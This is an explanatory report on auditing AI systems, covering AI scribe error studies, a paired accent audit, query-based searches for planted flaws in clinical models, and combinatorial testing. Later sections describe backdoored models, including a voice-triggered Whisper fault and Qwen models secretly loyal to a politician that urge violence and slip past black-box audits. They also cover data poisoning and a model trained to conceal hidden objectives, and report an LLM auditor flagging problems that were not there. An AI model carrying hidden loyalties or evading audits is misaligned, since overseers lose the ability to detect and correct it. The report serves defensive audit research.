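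The clearest failures involved speech impairments. The scribe recognised nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate but far fewer from speakers with a phonological impairment, a disorder in which a person leaves out or substitutes speech sounds in regular patterns. Draper and colleagues used public recordings of non-medical speech, so they could measure only the transcripts. They compared recognition with a perfect score rather than with recognition of the same words from an unimpaired speaker. Differences in recording quality or speakers' ages could explain some of the loss, but the result is a strong reason to include speakers with these impairments in a proper paired test.

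### Visits with an interpreter

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues tested whether an interpreter's mistakes end up in the notes AI scribes write. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), medical students acted out five Spanish–English visits containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and two commercial scribes wrote notes from the recordings. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12.

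When the interpreter misreported the patient's words to the clinician, one scribe repeated the error in eight of ten cases and the other in all ten. When the interpreter misreported the clinician's words to the patient, the figures fell to three and two out of ten. These lower figures are only partly reassuring, because an error missing from the note may still have reached the patient. In one visit, the clinician recommended two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four hours. Both scribes' notes recorded six hours. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error the scribes had not repeated, although nothing in the notes showed that the patient had heard the wrong dose.

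A human who knew only English would also have written down most of the mistakes about what the patient said, because they could understand only the interpreter's version. An AI scribe that handles both languages can sometimes do better. When an interpreter left out a child's wheezing, only one of the two scribes recovered it from the original Spanish.

The totals depend partly on a coding rule. One clinician asked about black stools and bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and the two notes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as repeated interpreter errors. Excluding these cases lowers the totals from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11.

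To find out whether patients who need an interpreter get worse notes, an auditor would need English-only visits for comparison. The auditor could record each visit in three versions: entirely in English, with accurate interpretation, and with one planted interpreting error. Comparing the notes from the first two versions would measure the effect of interpreting, and comparing the notes from the last two would measure the effect of the error.

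### How the reviewer's instruction changes the error count

Any such comparison requires an error count, which depends heavily on the instructions given to the person or program counting. For *One note in three*, Sebastian Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. A language model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes, of which 5,898 remained after a filter for importance. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 surviving errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

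Fox and colleagues told the reviewer models to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. They then gave 1,295 of the proposed errors back to the stricter of the two models and asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected. With the same model and evidence, the share of errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of reviewer also mattered. Under the first instruction, the other model flagged 54.8% of the same notes.

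Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so the company could benefit if buyers worry about how vendors count errors. The study did not use Composo's commercial products for its results, and it published its prompts and the reviewers' verdicts. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they checked. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests the strict count is too low.

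In a paired test, reviewers must not know which arm a note comes from. Suppose each arm contains 1,000 possible errors, and a reviewer who expects trouble with accents confirms 12% of them for accented patients and 10% for the others. The audit would report 120 errors for accented patients and 100 for the others, even though the scribe performed equally well for both.

Applying the same standard to both arms removes that problem but does not guarantee a fair comparison. The strict reviewers upheld 24.6% of proposed inventions and only 6.1% of proposed omissions. Suppose an accent leads to 100 more omissions and 30 fewer inventions because the scribe catches less of what the patient says. The strict reviewers would report about six more omissions and seven fewer inventions, so the accented patients' notes would appear slightly better. Reviewers given the lenient instruction upheld 63% to 94%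 of proposed errors, depending on the type. For the same notes, they would report at least 35 more errors for the accented patients.

A lenient standard also causes problems if the auditor asks only whether each note contains an error. When 96.5% of notes do, one arm can hardly score worse than the other. The auditor should count errors of each type or, better, check each note against a list of facts written before the test.

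That list also helps because language models are poor at noticing what a note lacks. According to *One note in three*, models acting as judges usually recognised notes with added or altered content but performed close to chance on omissions. Listing the facts in the conversation and then checking each one was better, but an automated version still caught only 24.6% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging 2.7% of complete ones. If omissions really affected 10 percentage points more of one group's notes, a judge with those error rates would report a gap of only about 2 points:

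$$10\times(0.246-0.027)\approx 2.2$$

The auditor should also save the draft before the clinician edits it, because only the draft shows what the product wrote. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. They found terms from a list of stigmatising language in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians added such terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed them all from 2,371. Many of the matches were probably harmless, since the list includes "control" and "states", but the edits still changed the notes. An audit of final notes therefore measures the scribe and its users together, although those notes matter more to patients than the drafts do.

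### When one person's voice is the trigger

Some tests need particular voices because a speech model can be built to misbehave when it hears a specific person. Krčo and colleagues built such models. In their version of OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, the misbehaviour appeared in about 90% of the target's recordings and less than 2% of other people's. The attacker has to tamper with the model before anyone uses it, but does not need to alter the recordings afterwards.

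In one version, the model reversed the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing "not". A scribe with this fault could record symptoms that a particular patient had denied. The transcript would not look suspicious, because the altered sentences would be ones the patient might have said.

A test that feeds typed conversations to a scribe cannot find this fault, because typed text bypasses the speech recogniser. Searching saved transcripts for strange phrases won't help much either, since someone has to compare the transcript with what the person said. A test with recordings will also miss the fault unless it includes a voice that triggers it.

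Krčo and colleagues' work isn't evidence that any scribe on sale has such a trigger. In their experiments, further training on clean speech removed the trigger, but a hospital usually can't retrain a vendor's model. It can instead have each clinician read the same short passage, then compare the transcripts with the text. There are few enough clinicians to test them all, and their voices are part of every consultation. Testing every patient is impractical, but a patient who reports repeated errors could be asked to read the passage too.

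### A worked audit of one scribe

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI scribe omits more of what is said by patients with a Nigerian accent than by patients with the local one. It might choose to test accent because many of its patients are Nigerian and some have complained about their records.

The hospital writes scripts for 100 short consultations covering its usual range of complaints. In each, it marks ten facts that a good note must contain. Some of these facts should be expressed in ways that speech recognition often gets wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* identifies medication names, measurements, negation and left–right distinctions as persistent problems, along with very short answers such as "yes" and "no".

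Only the patient should mention the ten facts. If the doctor says "So you've had chest pain for two hours", the scribe can pick up the symptom from the doctor's voice, and the test may miss a problem with how the scribe processes the patient's voice. Doctors who habitually repeat what patients say will see a smaller gap in practice than the audit finds.

Twenty people with each accent read the patients' lines. The hospital matches them into 20 pairs by sex and approximate age, and each pair reads five scripts. With only one speaker per accent, a difference in results could come from that person's pace or pitch. Both versions of a script use the same recording of the doctor. The hospital records everyone in the same room with the same microphone and adjusts the recordings to equal loudness. Because both speakers in a pair read the same words, the test measures the effect of accent but not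 of differences in vocabulary and grammar, which need a separate test.

The scribe runs as deployed, with the usual template and device. Both versions use the same fictitious patient record, including the name, because the scribes in *One note in three* had no patient record and often invented missing details. In one case, a patient who said his name was John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". If that happened in only one version, the auditor would be comparing sexes as well as accents.

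The number of recordings depends on several assumptions, none of which comes from a study of scribes. The hospital should replace them with figures from a small pilot.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Facts that appear in one note of a pair but not the other | 10% |
| Smallest gap worth detecting | 5 percentage points, or one fact in every two consultations |
| Correlation between facts in the same script | 0.10 |
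| Correlation between facts in different scripts read by the same pair of speakers | 0.02 |
| Average length of a consultation | 8 minutes |
| Facts whose status changes when the same recording is replayed | 6% |

With these values, the sample-size formula from the résumé tests calls for about 310 independent pairs of facts. The 100 scripts provide 1,000 pairs, but facts from the same script or the same speakers are not independent. For each fact, nine others share its script and another 40 share only its speakers, so the clustering correction becomes

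$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1{,}000}{1+9\times0.10+40\times0.02}=\frac{1{,}000}{2.7}\approx 370$$

The margin above 310 allows for the extra uncertainty of having only 20 pairs of speakers. If the speakers vary more than assumed, the hospital should recruit more pairs, since adding scripts for the same people would help less.

The hospital plays each of the 200 recordings twice, which produces 400 notes and takes about 53 hours because the product listens in real time. Comparing the two notes from the same recording gives the noise floor. The hospital randomizes the order and plays both accents on every day of testing, so that a product update partway through affects both groups.

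Reviewers see only the text of each draft and a code number. They mark each of the ten facts as correct, vague, missing or reversed, following written rules with examples. The main outcome is the share of facts that are missing or reversed. The rules also need to cover facts that appear in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues checked 40 omissions that their reviewers had rejected, and found that the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact was elsewhere in the note. In this test, a fact anywhere in the note counts as present, and reviewers record its location separately.

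The same reviewer marks all the notes for a script, so an unusually strict reviewer affects the scores for both accents. The reviewer isn't told which notes belong together. A second reviewer independently marks a sample. The hospital then repeats the analysis with vague facts counted as missing. If the gap changes direction, the hospital should report both results.

For the main analysis, the hospital averages the gap for each pair of speakers and tests the 20 averages by randomly flipping their signs, as in the second pain study. It writes this plan down before playing the first recording. If the estimated gap were zero, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 3 points either way, so the hospital could rule out a 5-point gap under these assumptions.

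If there is a gap, the transcripts can help locate the cause. A symptom missing from the transcript points to the speech recogniser, while one that appears in the transcript but not in the note points to the language model. The hospital could also ask the vendor to run corrected transcripts through the language model. If the gap disappears, better speech recognition should fix it.

### When the product changes without notice

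The audit's results apply to the version the hospital tested, and vendors may change the product at any time. None of the three scribes in *One note in three* provided a version number, and Rabotin and colleagues warn that frequent unannounced updates limit how far anyone can reproduce their findings. The hospital therefore needs its own way to detect changes.

The hospital can keep 20 of the scripts, one from each pair of speakers, and replay both versions every month. This takes a little over five hours and checks 400 facts. If 6% normally change status between runs, the hospital should expect about 24 changes. Allowing for correlation within notes, random variation would produce 40 or more changes only about once in 100 months. The hospital could therefore repeat the check the next day if 40 or more facts change, and rerun the full audit if the second check also finds 40 or more.

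If an update changed the status of 15% of facts, the monthly check would detect it about 98% of the time. But 20 scripts are too few to detect a modest change in the gap between accents, so the hospital should also repeat the full audit once a year, whenever it changes the microphone, template or language settings, and whenever the vendor announces a new model.

The acceptable gap may also need revision. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, advises organisations to set thresholds from a local baseline and revisit them as use and the mix of patients change. For example, a hospital that starts using its scribe in a stroke clinic will need to test it on recordings of patients with slurred speech, whatever the accent audit found.

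## Clinical prediction models with planted flaws: searching for an unknown trigger by queries

Before making any recordings, the hospital in the scribe audit chose accent as the attribute to test. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it, and the search becomes much larger if the trigger may combine several attributes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how well a language model can search for a trigger with only black-box access.

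Liu and Yang used the public records of a 1990s trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train models that take 25 facts about a patient, such as age, sex, blood pressure and difficulty with language. Some models estimate the risk of death within six months, and others the risk of death or dependency. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each outcome, then made three flawed copies of each model, for a total of 32 models, 8 clean and 24 flawed.

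| Planted flaw | Models | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for patients who meet two or three conditions | 8 | Women who have lost part of their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| A known risk factor counts the wrong way | 8 | Older age lowers the risk of death | 21 of 24 |
| A sudden jump or drop in risk at a cut-off | 8 | Risk drops when systolic blood pressure exceeds 179 | 24 of 24 |

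The flaws in the first row resemble the trigger in Wong's triage study, which was being both young and female. Six of the eight flaws needed two conditions and two needed three. Each flaw lowered the model's log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It wrote short programs that invented patients, passed them to the model and read back the log-odds. It was told to look for the three kinds of problem in the table, but not that anyone had planted one or how to search. It audited each model three times in separate sessions. A typical session lasted 16 minutes and used 12 programs, each of which could submit many patients.

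### Detections and false alarms

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses all came from one clinical model, which had the smallest of the eight reversals. Runs on the same clinical model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

Liu and Yang wrote a conventional program for this task, and it found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw it had to find, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had less help, but its instructions still named the kinds of problem to look for. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

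Across 96 runs, GPT-6 Astra also reported 1,132 problems that nobody had planted. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these against the audited model, and 655 (60%) failed under the rule they had set in advance. Most of the failures described something present in the model but too small to count, such as a slight step in risk at a certain age. But 164 reports (15% of those checked) described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

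A reported problem was therefore poor evidence that a model had a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and on average it listed more problems for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). The order of the list was more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, while the first problem listed for a clean model passed the check in only six of 24 runs. Someone with limited time could check only the first item on each list.

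In six further runs, Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra read the internal weights of two clean neural networks. They asked it to write a formula that imitated each network. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it could read the weights and 94.7% when it could not. This comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws, because neither network had one. The weights could not have revealed the flaws planted in other runs, because the query tool added each flaw to the model's output.

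### Why these models were easy to search

The stroke models have only 25 inputs, all numeric, and the auditor had a list of them. The same patient always gets the same log-odds, so the noise floor is zero. Queries take almost no compute.

One of the flawed logistic regressions shows how much this helps. Its planted flaw lowered the risk for patients with both a disorder of spatial perception and a severe type of stroke. Let *f*(1,1) be the log-odds for a patient with both features, *f*(0,0) for an otherwise identical patient with neither, and so on. An auditor can calculate

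$$D=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

In the clean model, each of these two features adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whether or not the other is present, so *D* is zero. In the flawed copy, *D* is exactly −1. Four queries reveal the flaw, and testing all 300 pairs of inputs this way takes at most 1,200 queries. The more flexible models have natural interactions, so the auditor has to look for unusually large values of *D* in those models.

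Suppose a language model reads a written case and answers "urgent" or "routine", and a trigger of the same strength lowers the chance of "urgent" from 50% to 27%. The auditor sees only one answer per query, so an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires running each of the four versions about 140 times, or about 560 queries for a single pair of attributes. With an AI scribe that listens to eight-minute consultations, this would take about 75 hours.

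Free text also has no fixed list of inputs, so a clinical note can contain an employer, a street or a turn of phrase that no auditor thought to vary. The auditor can still check any suspicion with new queries, as Liu and Yang did with GPT-6 Astra's reports, but needs one to start from.

### Eight profiles instead of a million

Suppose the auditor has listed 20 attributes, each of which a patient either has or lacks. These combine into 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible profiles. If the trigger involves only two attributes, the auditor needs only a set of profiles in which every pair of attributes appears in all four combinations of yes and no. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array, and software engineers use covering arrays to test programs with many settings.

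*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives a small example with three switches. In a clinical prediction model, the switches are patient attributes.

| Profile | Woman | Black | On Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

In any two columns, the four rows contain no–no, no–yes, yes–no and yes–yes. If a triage system treats Black women worse, profile 4 will reveal it. The auditor gives all four profiles the same symptoms, so a system that ignores these attributes should give all four the same answer. This matters because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, a thousand test inputs are little help to a tester who doesn't know what the outputs should be.

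Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, set out a recipe that works for 20 attributes with eight profiles. The first profile has every attribute. For the other seven, the auditor gives each attribute a "yes" in three profiles and a "no" in four, and never uses the same three profiles for two attributes. Any two attributes then appear together in the first profile. Because their sets of three differ, each attribute also appears somewhere without the other. And since the two sets fill at most six of the seven profiles, at least one profile has neither. The number of ways to choose three profiles from seven is

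$$\binom{7}{3}=35$$

so eight profiles are enough for up to 35 attributes. Seven profiles can cover at most 15.

### What a covering array misses

The small array contains no Black woman on Medicaid, although every pair of those attributes appears in it. A system that mistreats only patients with all three attributes would therefore pass the test. The auditor needs 18 profiles to include every combination of three attributes out of 20. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proved that 17 are too few, with the help of a computer search that ran for almost 512 days.

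Going from eight profiles to 18 adds few queries for a stroke model, but a noisy system needs many runs of each profile. If a trigger causes an obvious failure in only 10% of runs, the auditor needs 29 runs of a profile that contains it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a single clinical case, that is 232 queries for eight profiles and 522 for 18. The auditor needs far more runs if the failure is a small change in urgency, which also happens without the trigger.

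Some profiles may also be impossible. The first profile in Choi and colleagues' recipe has all 20 attributes, which can't describe a real patient if they include being over 80 and being pregnant. The auditor has to replace such a profile with several realistic ones. One behaviour can also hide another. Kuhn and colleagues describe a program that checks for one pair of conditions first, so when both pairs are present, it never reaches the faulty code for the second. Similarly, if DeepSeek-R1 refuses a request because the client is linked to Falun Gong, the auditor can't tell whether another attribute in the request would have made the model's code less secure.

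How many attributes to test in combination depends on how many a trigger is likely to need. Kuhn and colleagues report that a single input value was enough to cause 67% of failures in one NASA database system. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all software failures involve at most six values. But these failures came from accidental bugs in conventional programs. Someone who plants a backdoor can require as many conditions as they like, and a language model has no lines of code that test for one condition after another.

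In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) tested 18 older language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, by changing words for two attributes in the same text. About 17% of the errors they found did not appear when they changed either attribute alone. In one example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative. They then changed "British moviegoers" to "Pakistani moviegoers" and, elsewhere, "people" to "trans women". The classification stayed negative with either change alone but became positive with both.

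This could happen because the separate effects of the attributes add up, even if the model does not react to the combination itself. Suppose a model labels a review positive when a hidden score is above zero. If the original scores −0.5 and each change adds 0.3, one change leaves the label negative and two make it positive. An auditor who could see the scores, as GPT-6 Astra could with the stroke models, would have noticed the effect of each attribute separately. *HINTER* also counts any changed answer as a bias, so some of the GPT-3.5 cases may be noise. Still, an auditor who sees only labels and changes one attribute at a time would miss these cases, whatever their cause.

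### Isolating the trigger

A covering array can show that something is wrong without showing which attributes are responsible. Suppose only profile 4 in the small array, the Black woman who is not on Medicaid, gets a worse answer. Her sex alone can't be the trigger, because profile 3 is also a woman and gets the normal answer. Profiles 2 and 1 rule out her other two attributes as sole triggers in the same way. But the trigger could be any pair of her three attributes, or all three together.

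The auditor can settle this with three more queries, each changing one attribute of profile 4.

| Change to profile 4 | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Make the patient a man | Normal | Being a woman is necessary |
| Make the patient white | Normal | Being Black is necessary |
| Put the patient on Medicaid | Still worse | Insurance does not matter |

Each query forms a paired test with profile 4. *Causal Testing* (2018), a method for finding the causes of software bugs, similarly compares a failing input with a nearly identical one that works.

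With 20 attributes, the auditor starts with one profile that triggers the misbehaviour and one that does not, then changes the attributes of the first to match the second, one at a time. The auditor keeps each change if the misbehaviour continues and reverses it if the misbehaviour stops. After 20 queries, the attributes that still differ between the two profiles are usually the trigger. Checking every subset of the 20 attributes would take about a million queries.

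This procedure finds only one trigger, even if the profile contains two. *Locating minimal fault interaction in combinatorial testing* notes that real programs often have several. After finding the first trigger, the auditor should disable it by changing one of its attributes, leave the rest of the original profile unchanged, and check whether the model still misbehaves.

Noise can also send the search in the wrong direction, because every step depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the system misbehaves in 90% of runs when the trigger is present and in 10% when it is absent. With one run per step, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 12%. If the auditor takes the majority of seven runs at each step, the chance rises to about 95%, but the search takes 140 queries. Weak effects require many more. If the 8-point gap that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet is real, each step would need about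 400 responses per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) treats adaptive search as unsuitable for systems whose behaviour varies between runs. It instead uses locating arrays, fixed lists of tests designed so that different triggers make different sets of tests fail. An auditor still has to repeat the tests to be sure which ones failed. But a fixed list is easier to preregister, and the auditor can run it all at once, before the vendor has time to update the product.

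### Starting from a real failure

The misbehaving input could come from a patient whom a triage system wrongly sent home, rather than from a covering array. That patient's record may differ in hundreds of details from a similar record that the system handled correctly, so changing one detail at a time is slow. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a faster method called delta debugging, which tries large blocks of the input first and divides them when necessary. When printing a web page crashed the Mozilla browser, the method took 57 tests to reduce the page from 896 lines to the single line that caused the crash.

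A clinical note is harder to reduce because removing a sentence about chest pain should change the answer, so the auditor has to keep the clinical facts fixed and vary only the rest. The patient's title, first name and pronouns also have to change together, since a note that calls Mrs Smith "he" would introduce a new inconsistency. Cleve and Zeller had a similar problem when they searched 8,721 changes to a program for the one that had broken it, because most partial sets of changes did not produce a working program. Grouping related changes reduced the search from 470 tests to 97.

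## Models trained to favour a hidden principal: what auditors miss when they do not know the trigger

An auditor who tests combinations of attributes from a list can find a trigger only if the list includes every attribute in that trigger. Someone who plants a trigger has good reason to choose one that the list won't cover. A secret loyalty is a planted behaviour in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes two forms. In one, a password or a particular situation activates the loyalty. In the other, the model decides when and how to help its principal, so there may be no fixed trigger to find.

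In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of the first form and tested how much an auditor has to know to detect them.

### A loyalty with two conditions

Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician, whom they do not name. The versions have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user supports this politician and seems willing to take extreme action on the politician's behalf, the model encourages the user to act, even if that means violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

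The training set contained about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, both conditions held and the model encouraged the user. The others were near misses, in which the user either was not extreme or supported someone else, and the model refused.

On new conversations, the three models encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time when both conditions held. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme and at most 1% when the user supported another politician. Answers to ordinary questions hardly changed. Training on near misses kept the loyalty narrow, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly when the politician resembled the principal.

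### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger compared five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level, they sent every model five types of fixed prompt, with ten prompts of each type, and sent each prompt three times. Some prompts asked directly about hidden loyalties, some began a confession for the model to continue, and some had the model write the user's next message as well as its own.

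| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any type of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The kind of user who activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the kind of user | 17% |
| 5 | Both | Used only to verify the loyalty |

They tested seven trained models, including the one trained without near misses and three trained on diluted data. At the first three levels, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty.

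The zero at level 3 may be due to the fixed prompts, which were mostly attempts to make the model confess. An auditor who knows what kind of user activates the loyalty could instead pose as one. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that probes a model through longer conversations and can play a part. Petri found nothing at level 3 either, but it had only 20 conversations per model and wasn't told which politician to support. If 200 politicians were plausible and it tried a different one in each conversation, it would have had a 10% chance of including the right one.

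The 17% at level 4 comes from five of 30 responses to direct questions, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 7% and 34%. It is a rate per response, so an auditor who sent all 30 questions would have received five true confessions. They would be hard to recognise, because models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties. The researchers' judge model flagged 106 responses across the study, and only 71 described the real loyalty. Lamerton and Roger could check each flagged response against the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor cannot do.

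A model's denials are no more reliable than its confessions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's sex. An auditor of such a model would get better evidence from its replies than from asking the model about them.

### Swapping in other politicians

To confirm whom the 7-billion-parameter model favoured, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit with four other politicians in place of the principal. With the fixed prompts, the model showed the loyalty in 18% of responses about the principal and in 4% to 8% of responses about the others. Petri's conversations also scored higher for the principal on three of four measures of harmful behaviour.

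This is a paired test in which the attribute is the politician's name. It works because the auditor already knows which name to use and what kind of user to imitate. When Petri had the name but not the kind of user, swapping politicians made no meaningful difference.

Comparing the trained model with the untrained original matters because models can give harmful answers without being loyal to anyone. In Petri's level 5 conversations, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20, but the untrained original appeared to show it in 14 of 20. An auditor who only counted harmful answers would have suspected the original instead of the trained model.

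Once the auditor knows both conditions, a few pairs are enough to detect the behaviour. On the new conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model encouraged extreme supporters of the principal 69.5% of the time and extreme supporters of other politicians in none of 100 cases. Ten such pairs would give about seven discordant ones, all in the same direction. The chance of getting at least six is about 85%. If either direction were equally likely, six discordant pairs would all go the same way only 3% of the time.

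### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

An auditor who knows neither condition might submit random cases and hope that one contains the trigger. If a share *ε* of cases contains it, the chance that *n* cases all miss it is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a trigger in one case in 1,000, the auditor has a 95% chance of meeting it when

$$(1-0.001)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000$$

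This assumes that the system is otherwise noiseless, that the trigger always works and that the auditor recognises the result. If the trigger works only 70% of the time, as in the loyal models, the number rises to about 4,300.

Encouragement to commit violence is easy to recognise. A slightly less urgent triage level is not, so the auditor has to compare pairs. Suppose the trigger changes the outcome in one pair in 1,000, always to the disadvantage of the same group, and another 10% of pairs differ by chance. The average difference is then *d* = 0.001 and the discordant share is about *s* = 0.10. The formula from the résumé tests gives

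$$n\approx\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\times 0.10}{0.001^2}\approx 785{,}000\text{ pairs}$$

The auditor can avoid most of this work by retesting individual cases instead of relying on the average. Among 3,000 pairs, about 300 will differ by chance and about three because of the trigger. Suppose the chance differences all come from close cases, where each answer is a coin toss. When the auditor resubmits such a pair, it differs in the same direction as before one time in four. After six resubmissions, fewer than one of the 300 would be expected to have repeated its original result every time:

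$$300\times 0.25^6\approx 0.07$$

A pair with a fully reliable trigger would show the same difference every time. The whole procedure takes about 4,800 pairs. It needs more if the trigger works only some of the time and fails if the trigger depends on something that changes between runs, such as the date.

Both calculations also depend on the guess that one case in 1,000 contains the trigger. A hospital's files probably contain no cases in which a patient tells the triage system that they would commit violence for a particular politician. If so, the auditor would not detect the loyalty no matter how many of those files they submitted.

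### How far the formal limits reach

Srivastava (2026) tries to prove how much an auditor can miss in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. The main result compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. The trigger appears in a share *ε* of test cases but in a larger share *δ* of cases in real use. Each triggered case adds *L* to the unsafe model's harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its average harm in real use is *δL* higher than the safe model's.

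If none of the test cases contains the trigger, the two models give the auditor exactly the same evidence. Any estimate that is accurate for one must be wrong for the other. With *m* random test cases, Srivastava proves that the auditor's expected error, for at least one of the models, is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one test case in 1,000 but in 20% of real cases, and adds 0.5 to the harm each time. The unsafe model's average harm in real cases is then 0.1 higher than the safe model's. The expected error is at least 0.023 after 100 test cases and at least about 0.001 after 3,000.

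That bound applies to an auditor who draws test cases at random. Srivastava's second bound covers auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. It assumes a trigger scattered at random over all inputs, so that no query is a better guess than any other. But a scattered trigger is just as rare in real use as in testing. If it affects one input in 1,000, the bound guarantees an average error of no more than 0.00025. That gives little information about average harm, although a rare failure can still be disastrous for the person it affects.

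The third result uses cryptography. The trigger works like a password that the model can check but that nobody can produce without a secret key. Under standard but unproven assumptions, auditors could not find it with any feasible number of queries. The model must perform the check exactly, which ordinary training on examples doesn't usually achieve.

The first two bounds also require that the unsafe model never differs from the safe one unless the trigger is present. In practice, other inputs often set off the planted behaviour too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can do so. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with the trigger "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". At one point in training, it fired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and after 16,000 examples it still fired on 1%.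 If a backdoor fired on 1% of ordinary inputs, an auditor who tested about 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe the worst case and that ordinary trained models may not behave this way. The paper extends the bounds to imperfect triggers, but its formula for auditors who adapt their queries gives zero where it should reproduce the original bound, so the mathematics doesn't establish how much leakage helps auditors. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that leakage may not help much against a carefully trained loyalty, because training on near misses made their models refuse in most situations that resembled the trigger.

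### Searching the training data

Auditors inside a company may be able to read the data that created the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyalty conversations into ordinary chats and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random samples from each mix were. When loyalty conversations made up 12.5% of the mix, they accounted for five of the seven samples with the highest rating. When they made up about 3%, they accounted for one of the three samples with that rating.

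Lamerton and Roger argue that one such sample would be enough to start an investigation. That is plausible for a small dataset, but the monitor also gave its highest rating to about 2% of the harmless chats. At that rate, 10 million harmless documents would produce about 200,000 false alarms. Checking a random sample would not help much if the poisoned data were rare. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If those were hidden among 10 million others, a sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of including one. An attacker may also be able to pass on a behaviour through examples that look innocent.

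Searching works better when the auditor has an idea of what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented quirks of these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model.

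The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed after more than 70 hours. One of the successful teams also used the model only through prompts, but it could search the training data. It got the model to continue a private note about what not to mention, noticed that the continuations referred to reward models, and planned to search the data for that phrase. A coincidence involving a fictional name led the team to the same documents slightly sooner than the search would have.

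The experiment probably overstates how much access to the training data helps auditors, because about one document in 10,000 openly described the quirks. Only one team worked without the data, so differences in skill between teams could also explain part of the result. Anthropic later rebuilt the model and found that it again withstood black-box testing.

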